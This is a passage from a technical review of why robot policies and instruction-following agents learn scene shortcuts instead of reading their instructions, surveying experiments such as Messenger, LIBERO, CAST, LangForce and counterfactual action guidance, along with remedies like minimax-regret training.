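The linear model that Xing and colleagues analyse shows how this works. Let the correct output $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the instruction supplies a feature $u=y$, the scene supplies a larger one, $v=3y$, and the model predicts $w_1u+w_2v$. Either feature alone is enough to predict $y$. The weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes each in proportion to the size of its feature, so $w_2$ grows three times as fast as $w_1$. The error reaches zero when $w_1+3w_2=1$, which happens at $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$. The scene then accounts for 0.9 of the prediction and the instruction for 0.1, so if the two conflict, the prediction follows the scene. Further training doesn't correct this, because the error on the training data is already zero.

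The collections in Open X-Embodiment differ much more in their images than in the wording of their instructions, which gives the scene this kind of advantage. *LA4VLA* (2026) points to another advantage, which is that hundreds or thousands of images can accompany a single instruction.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately biased one of their maze games towards a proxy goal. In the game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The agent's observation marks the position of the cheese once and that of the dish six times, to encourage the agent to go for the dish. Even so, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough for ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour in this game. Such a bias seems to matter most when the training data never, or almost never, separate the two cues.

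The coloured square suggests that training doesn't always favour an instruction-blind policy just because that policy has one fewer input. The policy didn't learn a code of ten colours, which is about as simple as a rule can be. How simple a rule is for a network depends on what the network can already represent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) draws a similar distinction for image classifiers, between how well a feature predicts the answer and how easily the network can extract it, which it calls availability. Its experiments and theory show that availability can outweigh predictive power.

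That distinction also suggests a rival explanation for Xie and Alanwar's result. The policy may have followed language over the square because the square was inconspicuous, covering only 1/64 of the image, rather than because language had a head start from pretraining. Testing a larger square, or a policy whose language pathway starts from random weights, would help decide between the two. The head-start explanation is also a little too flexible as it stands. The policy follows language over the square, but it follows layout over language in LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT has the same pretrained language. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the vision encoder already representing layouts. That may well be right, but predicting which cue a policy will follow would require measuring how fast it learns from each cue on its own. Xie and Alanwar also caution that the pattern across LIBERO's suites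 is a correlation over three cases.

If the head-start explanation is correct, a pretrained policy has an advantage over one that starts from scratch, because it may keep using its instruction even where reward doesn't require it. Fine-tuning can erode this advantage, but how much depends on more than the data. In *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhang and Bisk (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on the same LIBERO data with an optimizer that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. This raised success on swapped instructions by a relative 56% to 217% on three benchmarks.

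### Searching for the cases that matter

All the remedies so far require someone to know what the link is. Xing and colleagues added a third object because they knew the camera revealed the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigate a training method that automatically searches for informative situations.

It relies on regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and what the best possible policy would earn there:

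$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training tries to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible. An agent that ignores the coin in a CoinRun level where the coin has moved loses very little on average if such levels are rare, but in that one level its regret can be close to 1.

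Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the resulting policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee holds however rare the informative levels are.

In practice, an algorithm has to find the levels with high regret. The researchers tested two methods. The simpler one stores the levels where the current policy's regret seems highest, trains on them, and regularly checks new levels for better candidates. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in each level. The realistic estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also used the exact value, which they found by solving each maze with a program.

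Ordinary training needed about 10% informative levels in two of the three games. In one of those two, where the cheese usually lies in the corner of the maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero that was tested, down to 0.001%. At zero, there were no informative levels for it to store, so it worked only if its random changes could turn an uninformative level into an informative one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

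The realistic estimate of regret was less dependable. In the third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this game. The informative levels have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high reward in them by chance. If it has never done well in a level, its best result so far is no higher than its usual one, so the estimated regret is close to zero however badly it is doing, and the search skips the level.

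These games have no written instructions, but the method extends naturally to agents that receive them. A level would be a scene paired with an instruction, and a policy that did the scene's usual task regardless of the instruction would have high regret whenever the instruction was for a different task. The search could find such pairs even if no one knew which feature of the scene the policy was using. When a scene comes with only one task, replacing its instruction with another feasible one makes the level informative, and a language model can write the replacement.

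The harder requirement is a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but a pretrained judge may be least reliable there. Its mistakes would also distort the search for high-regret tasks. If the judge mistakenly passed one attempt at an impossible task, the best recorded score would be 1 while the average stayed near 0. The task would then appear to have very high regret, and training would keep returning to it.

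## Evidence from reinforcement learning and from language models

Nearly all the robot policies that ignored their instructions had learned by imitation, whereas the proposal is to train agents by reward. Agents trained by reward might still fail to understand a new instruction, or they might understand it but act on a familiar cue instead. Most experiments test for only one of these failures, and avoiding one is weak evidence that an agent would avoid the other.

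### What changes when the agent learns from reward

A policy trained by imitation learns only from situations that a demonstrator got into. A reinforcement learning agent also learns from situations it causes itself, such as having dropped an object, and it gets no reward for doing the wrong task.

However, *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), which fine-tunes vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning, points out that the reward for an attempt depends on whether the robot completes the task, not on the prompt that led to the attempt. If the task is to open a drawer, the robot earns a reward of 1 for opening it even if its prompt was "pull the handle toward you". A robot that ignores the prompt and opens the drawer out of habit earns the same reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) had already noted that agents often don't need their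 full instructions to solve the underlying problem.

Reward can even be a weaker corrective than imitation once an agent has settled on a cue. Take the red and blue blocks again, with a lamp beside the named block in a share $p$ of episodes. Let $w_l$ and $w_v$ measure how strongly the policy follows the instruction and the lamp. The policy touches the named block with probability $\sigma(w_l+w_v)$ when the lamp is beside that block and $\sigma(w_l-w_v)$ when it isn't, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its average reward is

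$$J=p\,\sigma(w_l+w_v)+(1-p)\,\sigma(w_l-w_v).$$

Suppose the policy gives no weight to the instruction yet and follows the lamp with probability $s$. The pressure to start using the instruction is the slope of $J$ with respect to $w_l$. The corresponding slope for imitation is that of the average log-probability of the demonstrator's choice:

$$\text{reward: } s(1-s),\qquad \text{imitation: } p(1-s)+(1-p)s.$$

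With $p=0.98$, a policy that follows the lamp 90% of the time has slopes of 0.09 for reward and 0.12 for imitation. At 99.9%, the slopes are 0.001 for reward and 0.021 for imitation. The policy almost never touches the block without the lamp, so it has almost no successes there to learn from. Imitation still supplies these examples because the demonstrator goes to the named block regardless of what the policy would do. An agent trained by reward has to learn to follow the instruction before it follows the lamp almost every time, or its training has to keep it exploring. Many algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour partly for this reason.

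### Rooms where the agent has to read

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated 3D room. Each episode placed two objects at random positions and gave the agent an instruction such as "find a toothbrush" or "lift a helicopter". Finding or lifting the wrong object ended the episode with no reward, so an agent that ignored the text could succeed only about half the time. The agents achieved nearly perfect scores in training, so they must have used the instructions.

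They also followed many new instructions. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost every time. An agent that had practised putting some objects on a bed or a tray put other familiar objects there in over 90% of trials. In another task, the instruction named a colour and a shape, and the wrong object sometimes matched the colour and sometimes the shape, so the agent had to use both words. It was right 97% of the time on combinations it had never trained on.

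Negation was harder. The agents were trained to "find" each object and to find something that was "not" a particular object, but the negated instructions covered only some of the objects. When they covered six objects, accuracy on negating the others was 40%, which is below chance. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 objects and 78% with 100. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on six had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. An agent can earn full reward in training with that interpretation, so its behavior can depend on every word of an instruction even if it hasn't learned what one of the words means.

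Besides the number of words, what the agent saw also affected how well it generalised. In a reduced version of the putting task, agents scored 63% on new instructions in the 3D room but only 40% in a flat grid viewed from above. Centring the grid view on the agent raised this to 60%. Hill and colleagues also compared an agent that moved through the room with a classifier that saw one still image and had to say whether the named object was on the left or right. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right every time and the classifier 80% of the time. They attribute this difference to the many views the agent gets as it moves, which is one advantage of learning from situations its own actions create.

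None of these experiments tested whether an agent would follow an instruction that conflicted with a habit. The objects and their positions were random, so no cue in the room had ever predicted the task.

### Messenger

Messenger, a set of small grid games, does create such a conflict. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) built it to test whether agents could learn to read from reward alone, in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In each game, one character carries a message, another is the goal, and a third is an enemy. The agent has to fetch the message and take it to the goal. A short manual describes each character's role in sentences written by crowdworkers, and the same characters can change roles between games. Two games can therefore look identical but reward different actions.

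The agents trained on 44 games. In the 32 test games, no character was the message carrier or the goal if it had held that role in training. An agent that looked for the message by going to characters that had carried it in training would therefore always go to the wrong one. The table shows how often three agents won. In stage 1, the characters stand still and the agent only has to reach the right one. In stage 2, they can move and the agent has to complete the whole delivery.

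| Agent | Stage 1, training games | Stage 1, new games | Stage 2, training games | Stage 2, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 98% | 2.5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| EMMA | 88% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Given the match between descriptions and characters | 97% | 97% | 96% | 87% |

The txt2π agent, an existing design for games with manuals, did worse in new games than random play, which won 7.8% and 2.1% of the time. In stage 1, walking up to one of the three characters at random would win a third of the time. The agent won only 2.5% of the time, so it was systematically choosing the wrong character. Hanjie and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the roles it saw in training.

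EMMA, the paper's own design, finds the description that best matches each character and replaces the character's identity with what that description contains. The part of the network that chooses actions receives "this one has the message" and never "this one is the queen", so it can't learn to respond to the queen in a fixed way. This probably explains much of EMMA's success, though the two designs differ in other ways. Some support comes from an agent that needed no language because it received the characters' identities and a symbolic list of their roles. It won 89% of the training games in stage 1 but only 18% of the new ones. Difficulty with English can't explain that gap, although the agent may also have failed to interpret lists that gave familiar characters unfamiliar roles.

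Messenger also shows that reward can teach the meanings of words. Half of the twelve characters appear in many combinations, so an agent could learn that "aircraft" means the plane because the two tend to occur together. But the mage, the sword and the orb appear only as a trio, as do the dog, the bird and the fish, so an agent can't use co-occurrence to tell the members of a trio apart. In stage 1, a method that matched words to characters by counting co-occurrences won 51% of the training games with these trios and 97% of the others. EMMA won 87% of the games with the trios and 88% of the others, so it had learned these names from the consequences of its actions.

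This kind of learning was fragile. EMMA couldn't learn stage 2 unless it had trained on stage 1 first. In stage 3, two characters can look the same, and the manual distinguishes them by how they move, for example as "the fleeing mage". EMMA won 22% of the training games and 10% of new games, while a human expert won 84%.

### Reward training for robots that can already read

VLAs start with a pretrained language model, so they don't have to learn the names of things from reward. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA to put an object on a plate in simulation, and compared supervised training on 16,000 demonstrations with reinforcement learning using PPO. Every training scene contained one object and one plate, so the robot could do the task without using the instruction. Some of the tests added a second object, so the correct choice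 depended on the instruction.

| Objects in the scene | Grasps the right one, supervised | Grasps the right one, reinforcement | Completes task, supervised | Completes task, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, from training | 92.2% | 97.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Two, from training | 79.7% | 82.3% | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| One, unseen | 81.8% | 87.5% | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Two, unseen | 65.6% | 75.0% | 29.7% | 57.8% |

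A robot that picked one of two objects without reading would be right about half the time. Both policies did much better, although neither kind of fine-tuning had required reading. They probably kept this ability from OpenVLA's earlier training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves semantic understanding as well as execution, but their figures support the claim about execution more strongly. Adding a second familiar object lowered the rate of correct grasps by 12.5 percentage points after supervised training and by 15.1 after reinforcement learning. With unseen objects, the drops were 16.2 and 12.5 points. These results do not consistently show that reinforcement learning made the robot better at choosing between objects. The evidence that it helped the robot complete the task is clearer. With two familiar objects, the supervised policy completed 77% of the attempts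 in which it grasped the right object, and the reinforcement learning policy completed 91%. When the experimenters moved the object mid-attempt, the supervised policy succeeded 28.6% of the time and the reinforcement learning policy 74.5%, probably because the reinforcement learning policy had practised recovering from its own mistakes.

In these scenes, as in Hill and colleagues' rooms, no usual task competed with the instruction. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a model in scenes where one did, before and after reward training. The π0.5 model had learned the four LIBERO suites by imitation, and they trained it further with PPO, rewarding success on the same instructions and scenes. The tests either changed the request in a familiar scene or kept the request and swapped the positions of objects. Each figure in the table is the success rate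 over 500 trials.

| Suite | New request, before | New request, after | Objects exchanged, before | Objects exchanged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 21.2% | 20.2% | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Object | 16.6% | 16.8% | 23.8% | 22.4% |
| Goal | 19.4% | 16.4% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Long | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

No figure changed by as much as four points. The reward training did raise success during training from about 80% to 88%, but it did so by making the robot better at what it already did. The theory predicts this, because outside the Goal suite the robot rarely lost reward by ignoring its instruction.

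The experiment used one random seed and 40 rounds of training, so longer training might have achieved more. It also leaves the proposal largely untested, because even in the Goal suite, Chen, Hou and colleagues rewarded the robot for only ten tasks in the shared scene. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on game agents trained by reward on large numbers of written goals, which would be the closest to what the proposal describes.

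*CounterAlign* (2026) identifies a related gap in offline reinforcement learning, where a robot learns from a fixed set of recordings. Existing methods mostly reward task success or progress, which doesn't directly address whether the robot connects language to its actions.

### How many instructions are enough

Language models allow much larger experiments on whether training on many instructions leads to understanding new ones. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, used a task simple enough that they could count the instructions exactly. The model receives a string of letters and a rule such as "replace aa with bac", and has to apply the rule to the first match, so "caaba" should become "cbacba". They trained small GPT-2 models by supervised learning, always on a million examples, and varied the number of different rules in those examples.

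Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new rules, even though they saw thousands of examples of each training rule, while models trained on more than 1,000 did so reliably. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) reports the same pattern, with a sharp transition at around 400 rules.

The same string can come with many rules, so a model can't do this task without using the rule. Models trained on few rules still failed to handle new ones, presumably because they memorized what to do for each rule. Incompatible tasks in the same scene force a policy to use its instruction, but the number of tasks also matters, because training on many different instructions makes the policy more likely to interpret a new one correctly.

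The threshold of several hundred is specific to this task and these models. Hill and colleagues' agents improved gradually as the number of objects rose from 6 to 100, and EMMA handled new games after training on only 44 because its design suited the problem. How the instructions differ also matters. When Zhang, Wang and Charton used only rules about highly regular strings, such as "aaabbbccc", models trained on 500 or fewer rules never succeeded on less regular strings. Mixing several kinds of regularity helped if there were enough rules. With 1,000 rules, generalization collapsed when a few rules took up too many of the examples, but with 10,000 it held up. Ten thousand tasks that fill in the blanks of one template may therefore help much less than ten thousand more varied tasks.

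They found a similar benefit in Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, which they fine-tuned to apply rules of algebra. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules made the model better at applying new ones.

### Instructions that the reward leaves out

Language models that understand an instruction don't always obey it, and training them to reason can make this worse. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added simple constraints to 420 mathematics problems, such as answering in Chinese, using no commas, or ending with a given phrase. A program can check each constraint. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints in a problem only 50.71% of the time. The constraints also made most models worse at the mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

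Fu and colleagues report that training models to reason made them less obedient, whether the models imitated long worked solutions or learned by reinforcement. They think a long chain of reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the final answer. In support of this, limiting the length of the reasoning made models more obedient, though less accurate.

The reward may also be a cause. Reinforcement learning for mathematics typically rewards the correct final answer. A model has to read the problem to earn that reward, but it can ignore a request in the same prompt to leave out commas if the reward doesn't depend on them. In the terms used for robots, the problem is material and the constraint is not. This explanation is compatible with the one about length. The comparison between models can't separate the two, because the models also differ in their starting points and training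 data.

*ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in or how long to reason. Several open models were tested, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models followed these instructions in fewer than 25% of their reasoning traces, and did so even less often on harder problems. These results come from open models of 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

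*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the CoinRun case than a missed constraint on commas, which doesn't show that the model was pursuing some other goal. A language model had to move through a small grid world to a goal stated in its prompt. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task also systematically influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress because they usually bring progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. If that is right, the model understood its instruction, but an association from its earlier training still affected what it did.

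## Training methods that make the instruction count

If a large task set still lets a policy ignore its instructions, designers can change the training data, change what training optimizes, or correct the policy's actions while the robot runs. Changing the data is the most direct remedy. Researchers first tried it on a large scale for the reverse problem, in which models used the text and ignored the image.

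### Paired images for the same question

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. Models trained on VQA, a popular dataset for this task, could often answer correctly without using the photograph. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) tried to give every question a second image with a different answer. Workers looked at the 24 images most similar to the original and chose one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. A model that sees only the question must get at least one image of such a pair wrong. The answers had to vary for each question, just as a robot's tasks have to vary within each scene. If they had been balanced only across the whole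 dataset, a model could still have learned that the answer to "Is there a clock?" is nearly always "yes".

Balancing the data only partly solved the problem. The accuracy of a model that saw only the questions fell from 48.2% to 43.0%. One model that also saw the images gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs before training on the balanced data and in 49.4% after. The share of pairs in which it got both images right rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%. One reason is that the pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions (few photographs make "yes" the right answer to "is the woman flying?"), and in about 9% of cases the new image had the same answer as the old one.

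Guessing also still worked, because the test questions had the same common answers as the training questions. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) rearranged the balanced data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The accuracy of the model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. The drop probably overstates how much the model had been guessing, because the new test requires answers that the model had hardly ever seen for that type of question.

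Later models, pretrained on far more data, had a similar weakness. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five of them with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They were always right about ordinary pictures, but were right only 25% of the time about altered ones, such as a puma with five legs. *CounterCount* (2026) also reports that a model's expectations can override what an image shows. Balancing one dataset doesn't remove the associations a model learned in other training.

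### New instructions for old recordings

A robot recording shows only what the robot did, so adding a second task to a scene normally requires a new demonstration. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) instead generates the extra examples from existing recordings.

1. A program divides the recording into segments and uses the robot's motion to label each with a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
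2. At a boundary between segments, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed, such as "navigate along the left wall". It also names the simple command that would begin this new task.
3. A small policy, trained only to follow simple commands, produces the movement.
4. The original image, the new instruction and the new movement become a training example.

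Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much the action depends on the instruction. If $c$ is the simple command, then

$$I(l;a\mid v)\ \ge\ H(c\mid v)-H(c\mid l,v).$$

The bound holds if the movement reveals which command produced it. The first term grows with the variety of commands used in a scene, and the second measures how uncertain the command remains once the instruction is known. With four equally likely commands and instructions that each identify exactly one, the bound is 2 bits. If 30% of the instructions were paired with a wrong command chosen at random, it would fall to 0.64 bits. Labelling errors can therefore considerably weaken the incentive to read the instruction without removing it.

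Eleven people checked a sample of the labels and accepted about 70% of the new instructions. The most common fault was a movement that didn't suit the scene, for example because it would probably have led to a collision. The generated movements last only eight steps, because no camera recorded what the robot would have seen next. The robot learns from them how to begin a different task but not how to finish it. This may be enough for navigation, since the instruction often matters most at a turn, as in the T-shaped maze.

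On 27 real-world navigation instructions, the resulting policy succeeded 53% of the time, 27 percentage points more than an otherwise identical policy trained without the generated examples. Glossop and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model choose simple commands while the robot was driving, but this performed poorly, so training on the generated examples was worth the effort.

They then generated 500,000 new instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. When the objects on the table suggested only one task, the new policy succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the standard policy in 32. With distracting objects added, the per-task counts add up to 32 successes for the new policy and 19 for the standard policy.

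The standard policy's failures suggest that it had a default task. With distractors present, it put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 trials when told to, but never put it in a pot or on a cloth. Without distractors, it succeeded with the pot in 8 of 10 trials, so it did have the skill for that task. The new policy succeeded 4 times with the plate, 8 with the pot and 2 with the cloth, so it was less reliable than the standard policy on the default task.

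The method needs no new robot time, but it needs a low-level policy that already works and many calls to a large model. Driving breaks down easily into a few simple commands. For the arm, Glossop and colleagues used existing models that could predict and carry out subtasks.

### Comparing the instructed policy with a scene-only policy

Lian and colleagues keep the data as they are and change the objective. Their method, LangForce, trains a scene-only policy $p(a\mid v)$ alongside the instructed policy $\pi(a\mid v,l)$ and tries to increase the log-likelihood ratio between them:

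$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,l)}{p(a\mid v)}=\log p(l\mid a,v)-\log p(l\mid v).$$

The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes once the policy has the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much the action helps someone guess the instruction. Suppose a robot faces two blocks and must pick up the one named. A policy that has the instruction picks the right block with probability 1, and a policy that sees only the scene picks it with probability 0.5, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is one bit. If the scene always comes with the same task, both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero.

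A single network can play both parts because a language model reads its input in order, and each position can use only what came before it. LangForce inserts 64 trainable positions and passes only their contents to the part of the network that generates movements. If they come between the image and the instruction, they reflect only the image and give the scene-only policy. If they come after the instruction, they give the instructed policy. With $\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}}$ for the ratio term, the total loss is

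$$\mathcal L=0.7\,\mathcal L_{\text{instructed}}+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{blind}}-0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{ratio}}.$$

The ratio term in the code is only loosely related to the formula. It compares how well the network predicts the words of the instruction with and without the 64 positions from the scene-only branch. Those positions have processed only the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. If the term helps, the reason may differ from the one in the derivation.

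Training methods that make the instruction count seem to help. Lian and colleagues measured success on the four tasks of SimplerEnv, the simulator where the policy they trained without instructions had almost never succeeded.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard policy | 55.2% |
| With the 64 extra positions | 57.5% |
| With both branches but no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

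A little over half of the gain came from changes made before adding the ratio term. Tripling that term's weight brought success back down to 61.6%. Training takes slightly longer than usual, but the finished robot needs no extra computation because it runs only the instructed branch.

The benchmark doesn't swap instructions within a scene, so the rise from 55.2% to 66.5% isn't direct evidence of better instruction following. A test on a real robot arm comes closer. Both policies were trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce then picked and placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, and the standard policy did so in 71. But because the scene was the same for every vegetable, this training set already required the policies to use the instruction.

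### Learning from the scene first

APT, by Xu and colleagues, trains a scene-only policy first and then adds language. In the first stage, the part of the network that generates movements learns from images alone, while the pretrained vision-language model stays fixed. In the second, new layers add the instruction and the whole policy trains together. Xu and colleagues argue that training everything at once lets a randomly initialized action network learn the visual shortcut and damage the vision-language model with poor learning signals. After the first stage, the policy has learned what it can from the scene, so only the instruction can reduce its error further.

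Xu and colleagues' bound implies, however, that the second stage provides no incentive to use the instruction either if the scene completely determines the task. The method's advantage may come more from protecting the language model than from any new incentive.

Their cleanest comparison uses simulated scenes with four objects. Any of the four might be the target, so the policy needed the instruction during training to identify it. The table compares the same architecture trained in one stage and in two.

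| Test | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| Unseen objects | 56% | 84% |
| Unseen containers | 66% | 92% |
| Unseen objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

The gains were largest where the policy had to apply its instruction to something new. APT needs no new labels, but it needs two long training runs. Results on unseen objects were much worse when Xu and colleagues left out the pretraining on large robot datasets.

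They also compared APT with LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the familiar LIBERO tasks. Half of the tests change the requested object but keep the scene the same, and the other half keep the request but swap the objects' positions. The success rates below are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Different object requested | Objects swapped | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% | 11% |
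| LangForce | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| APT | 28% | 27% | 27% |

LangForce responded to new requests far more often than π0.5 but did worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that it ties actions so closely to words that it neglects the layout. The three policies also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective. The best of the three failed nearly three-quarters of the time.

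### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Designers can also correct a finished policy. The counterfactual action guidance of Fang and colleagues computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{blind}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{instructed}}-a_{\text{blind}}).$$

Suppose the familiar object lies 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the requested one lies 10 cm to the left. Without an instruction, the policy moves the gripper 10 cm to the right. With one, it moves the gripper only 4 cm to the right, a shift of 6 cm towards the requested object. Guidance multiplies this shift by $\omega$, so $\omega=1$ changes nothing. With $\omega=1.5$ the gripper moves 1 cm to the right, and with $\omega=3$ it moves 8 cm to the left. With $\omega=5$ it would overshoot, moving 20 cm to the left. Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice,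 where too much guidance made movements inaccurate. They settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene.

The blind action can come from the same policy with its instruction blanked, which needs no training, or from a separate policy trained without instructions. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO-CF, where the robot should do a new task in a familiar scene.

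| Policy | New task: no guidance | New task: blanked instruction | New task: separate blind policy | Old task: no guidance | Old task: separate blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |

Guidance was better at stopping the wrong task than at producing the right one. With it, π0 did the old task much less often but hardly ever did the new one instead. π0.5 had the best result, but it succeeded at the new task only 21.7% of the time and still did the old task more often.

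Fang and colleagues tried training π0.5 to work both with and without instructions, so that the same policy could supply the blind action. Image generators that use this kind of guidance are commonly trained this way, with the text removed from some examples. With π0.5, success on the tasks targeting background objects fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. Fang and colleagues conclude that the blank instructions weakened the policy's use of language.

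The separate blind policy took about three hours to train on eight processors and nearly doubled the memory needed on the robot. Computing both actions raised the delay for each batch of 15 movements from 80 to about 133 milliseconds.

Another option is to generate several candidate actions and use a second model to select one. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) does this with rephrased instructions and a trained verifier, and reports improvements of up to 45% on real robots. This can only help if at least one of the candidate actions is right.

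### Distinctions that the data don't contain

If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, no training loss can distinguish between policies that differ only in how they would respond to a different instruction in that scene. LangForce's ratio averages zero there because the instruction never varies, and APT's second stage has no remaining error that the instruction could explain. Guidance can multiply the difference between the policy's actions with and without the instruction, but if the policy ignores the instruction completely, the multiplied difference is still zero for any $\omega$.

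These methods can still work in such scenes if the policy can use what it learned elsewhere. Pretraining may have taught it the word "plate", and other scenes may have taught it to grasp plates. A different objective or training order can make it more likely to apply that knowledge. But if no part of its training separated two instructions, nothing in the objective indicates which behaviour goes with which instruction.

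Fang and colleagues' real-robot experiments with extra demonstrations fit this account. The table gives π0.5's total successes across four alternative tasks, including the cup-and-basket task, with ten trials per task.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Without demonstrations of the alternatives, the guided policy succeeded eight times, all on one task at which the unguided policy had already succeeded three times. Neither policy succeeded at the other three tasks. Two demonstrations per task worked far better than guidance alone, and using both worked best. Lian and colleagues likewise call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution, and present LangForce as a way to get more out of existing recordings.

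### New instructions when a judge supplies the reward

Adding a new task to an old scene takes only a sentence with a pretrained judge, whereas imitation needs a demonstration or an artificial substitute. A language model can propose the instruction, the agent can attempt it, and the judge can score the result, so nobody has to produce the correct movement in advance. In the example of a thousand kitchens with one task each, adding nine more incompatible instructions per kitchen would cut the reward of a policy that ignores the instruction from 1 to 0.1. This would take 9,000 sentences and the agent's practice time. Designers may not need to cover every combination of scene and task, since Xing and colleagues' third object broke the link between camera and task with only partial overlap.

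The judge can also score one attempt under several instructions. If a robot lifts the plate when told to lift the mug, the recording is a failure for "lift the mug" and a success for "lift the plate". An algorithm that learns from stored attempts could use both scores, and the policy would learn from the contrast which difference in wording mattered.

The new instructions must be feasible, and Gemini's labels for CAST suggest that a model's proposals will often be flawed. An impossible instruction wastes practice, and does harm if the judge mistakenly rewards an attempt at it. More importantly, adding instructions makes reading them more useful only if the judge scores the alternatives differently.

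The other methods don't all carry over equally well. Guidance could help during practice. A policy that habitually does the old task rarely succeeds at the new one, so it has few successes to learn from, and raising its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7% would give it more. LangForce's ratio could be added to the reward as a bonus, but the bonus would have to stay small, because an agent can also earn it with a pointless gesture that varies with the instruction.

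APT's order of training looks riskier with reward than with imitation. A scene-only policy that learns by imitation picks up the whole range of things demonstrators did in a scene, and it can later use the instruction to select among them. A scene-only policy trained by reward tends to settle on the single most rewarding task. By the time it receives instructions, it may have almost stopped trying anything else. Including conflicting instructions from the start therefore seems safer for an agent trained by reward.

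## What the instruction leaves unsaid

A policy can depend on every word of its instruction and still attach the wrong meaning to one of them. Hill and colleagues' agents may have done this when they treated "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that a policy which uses its instruction has the intended goal.

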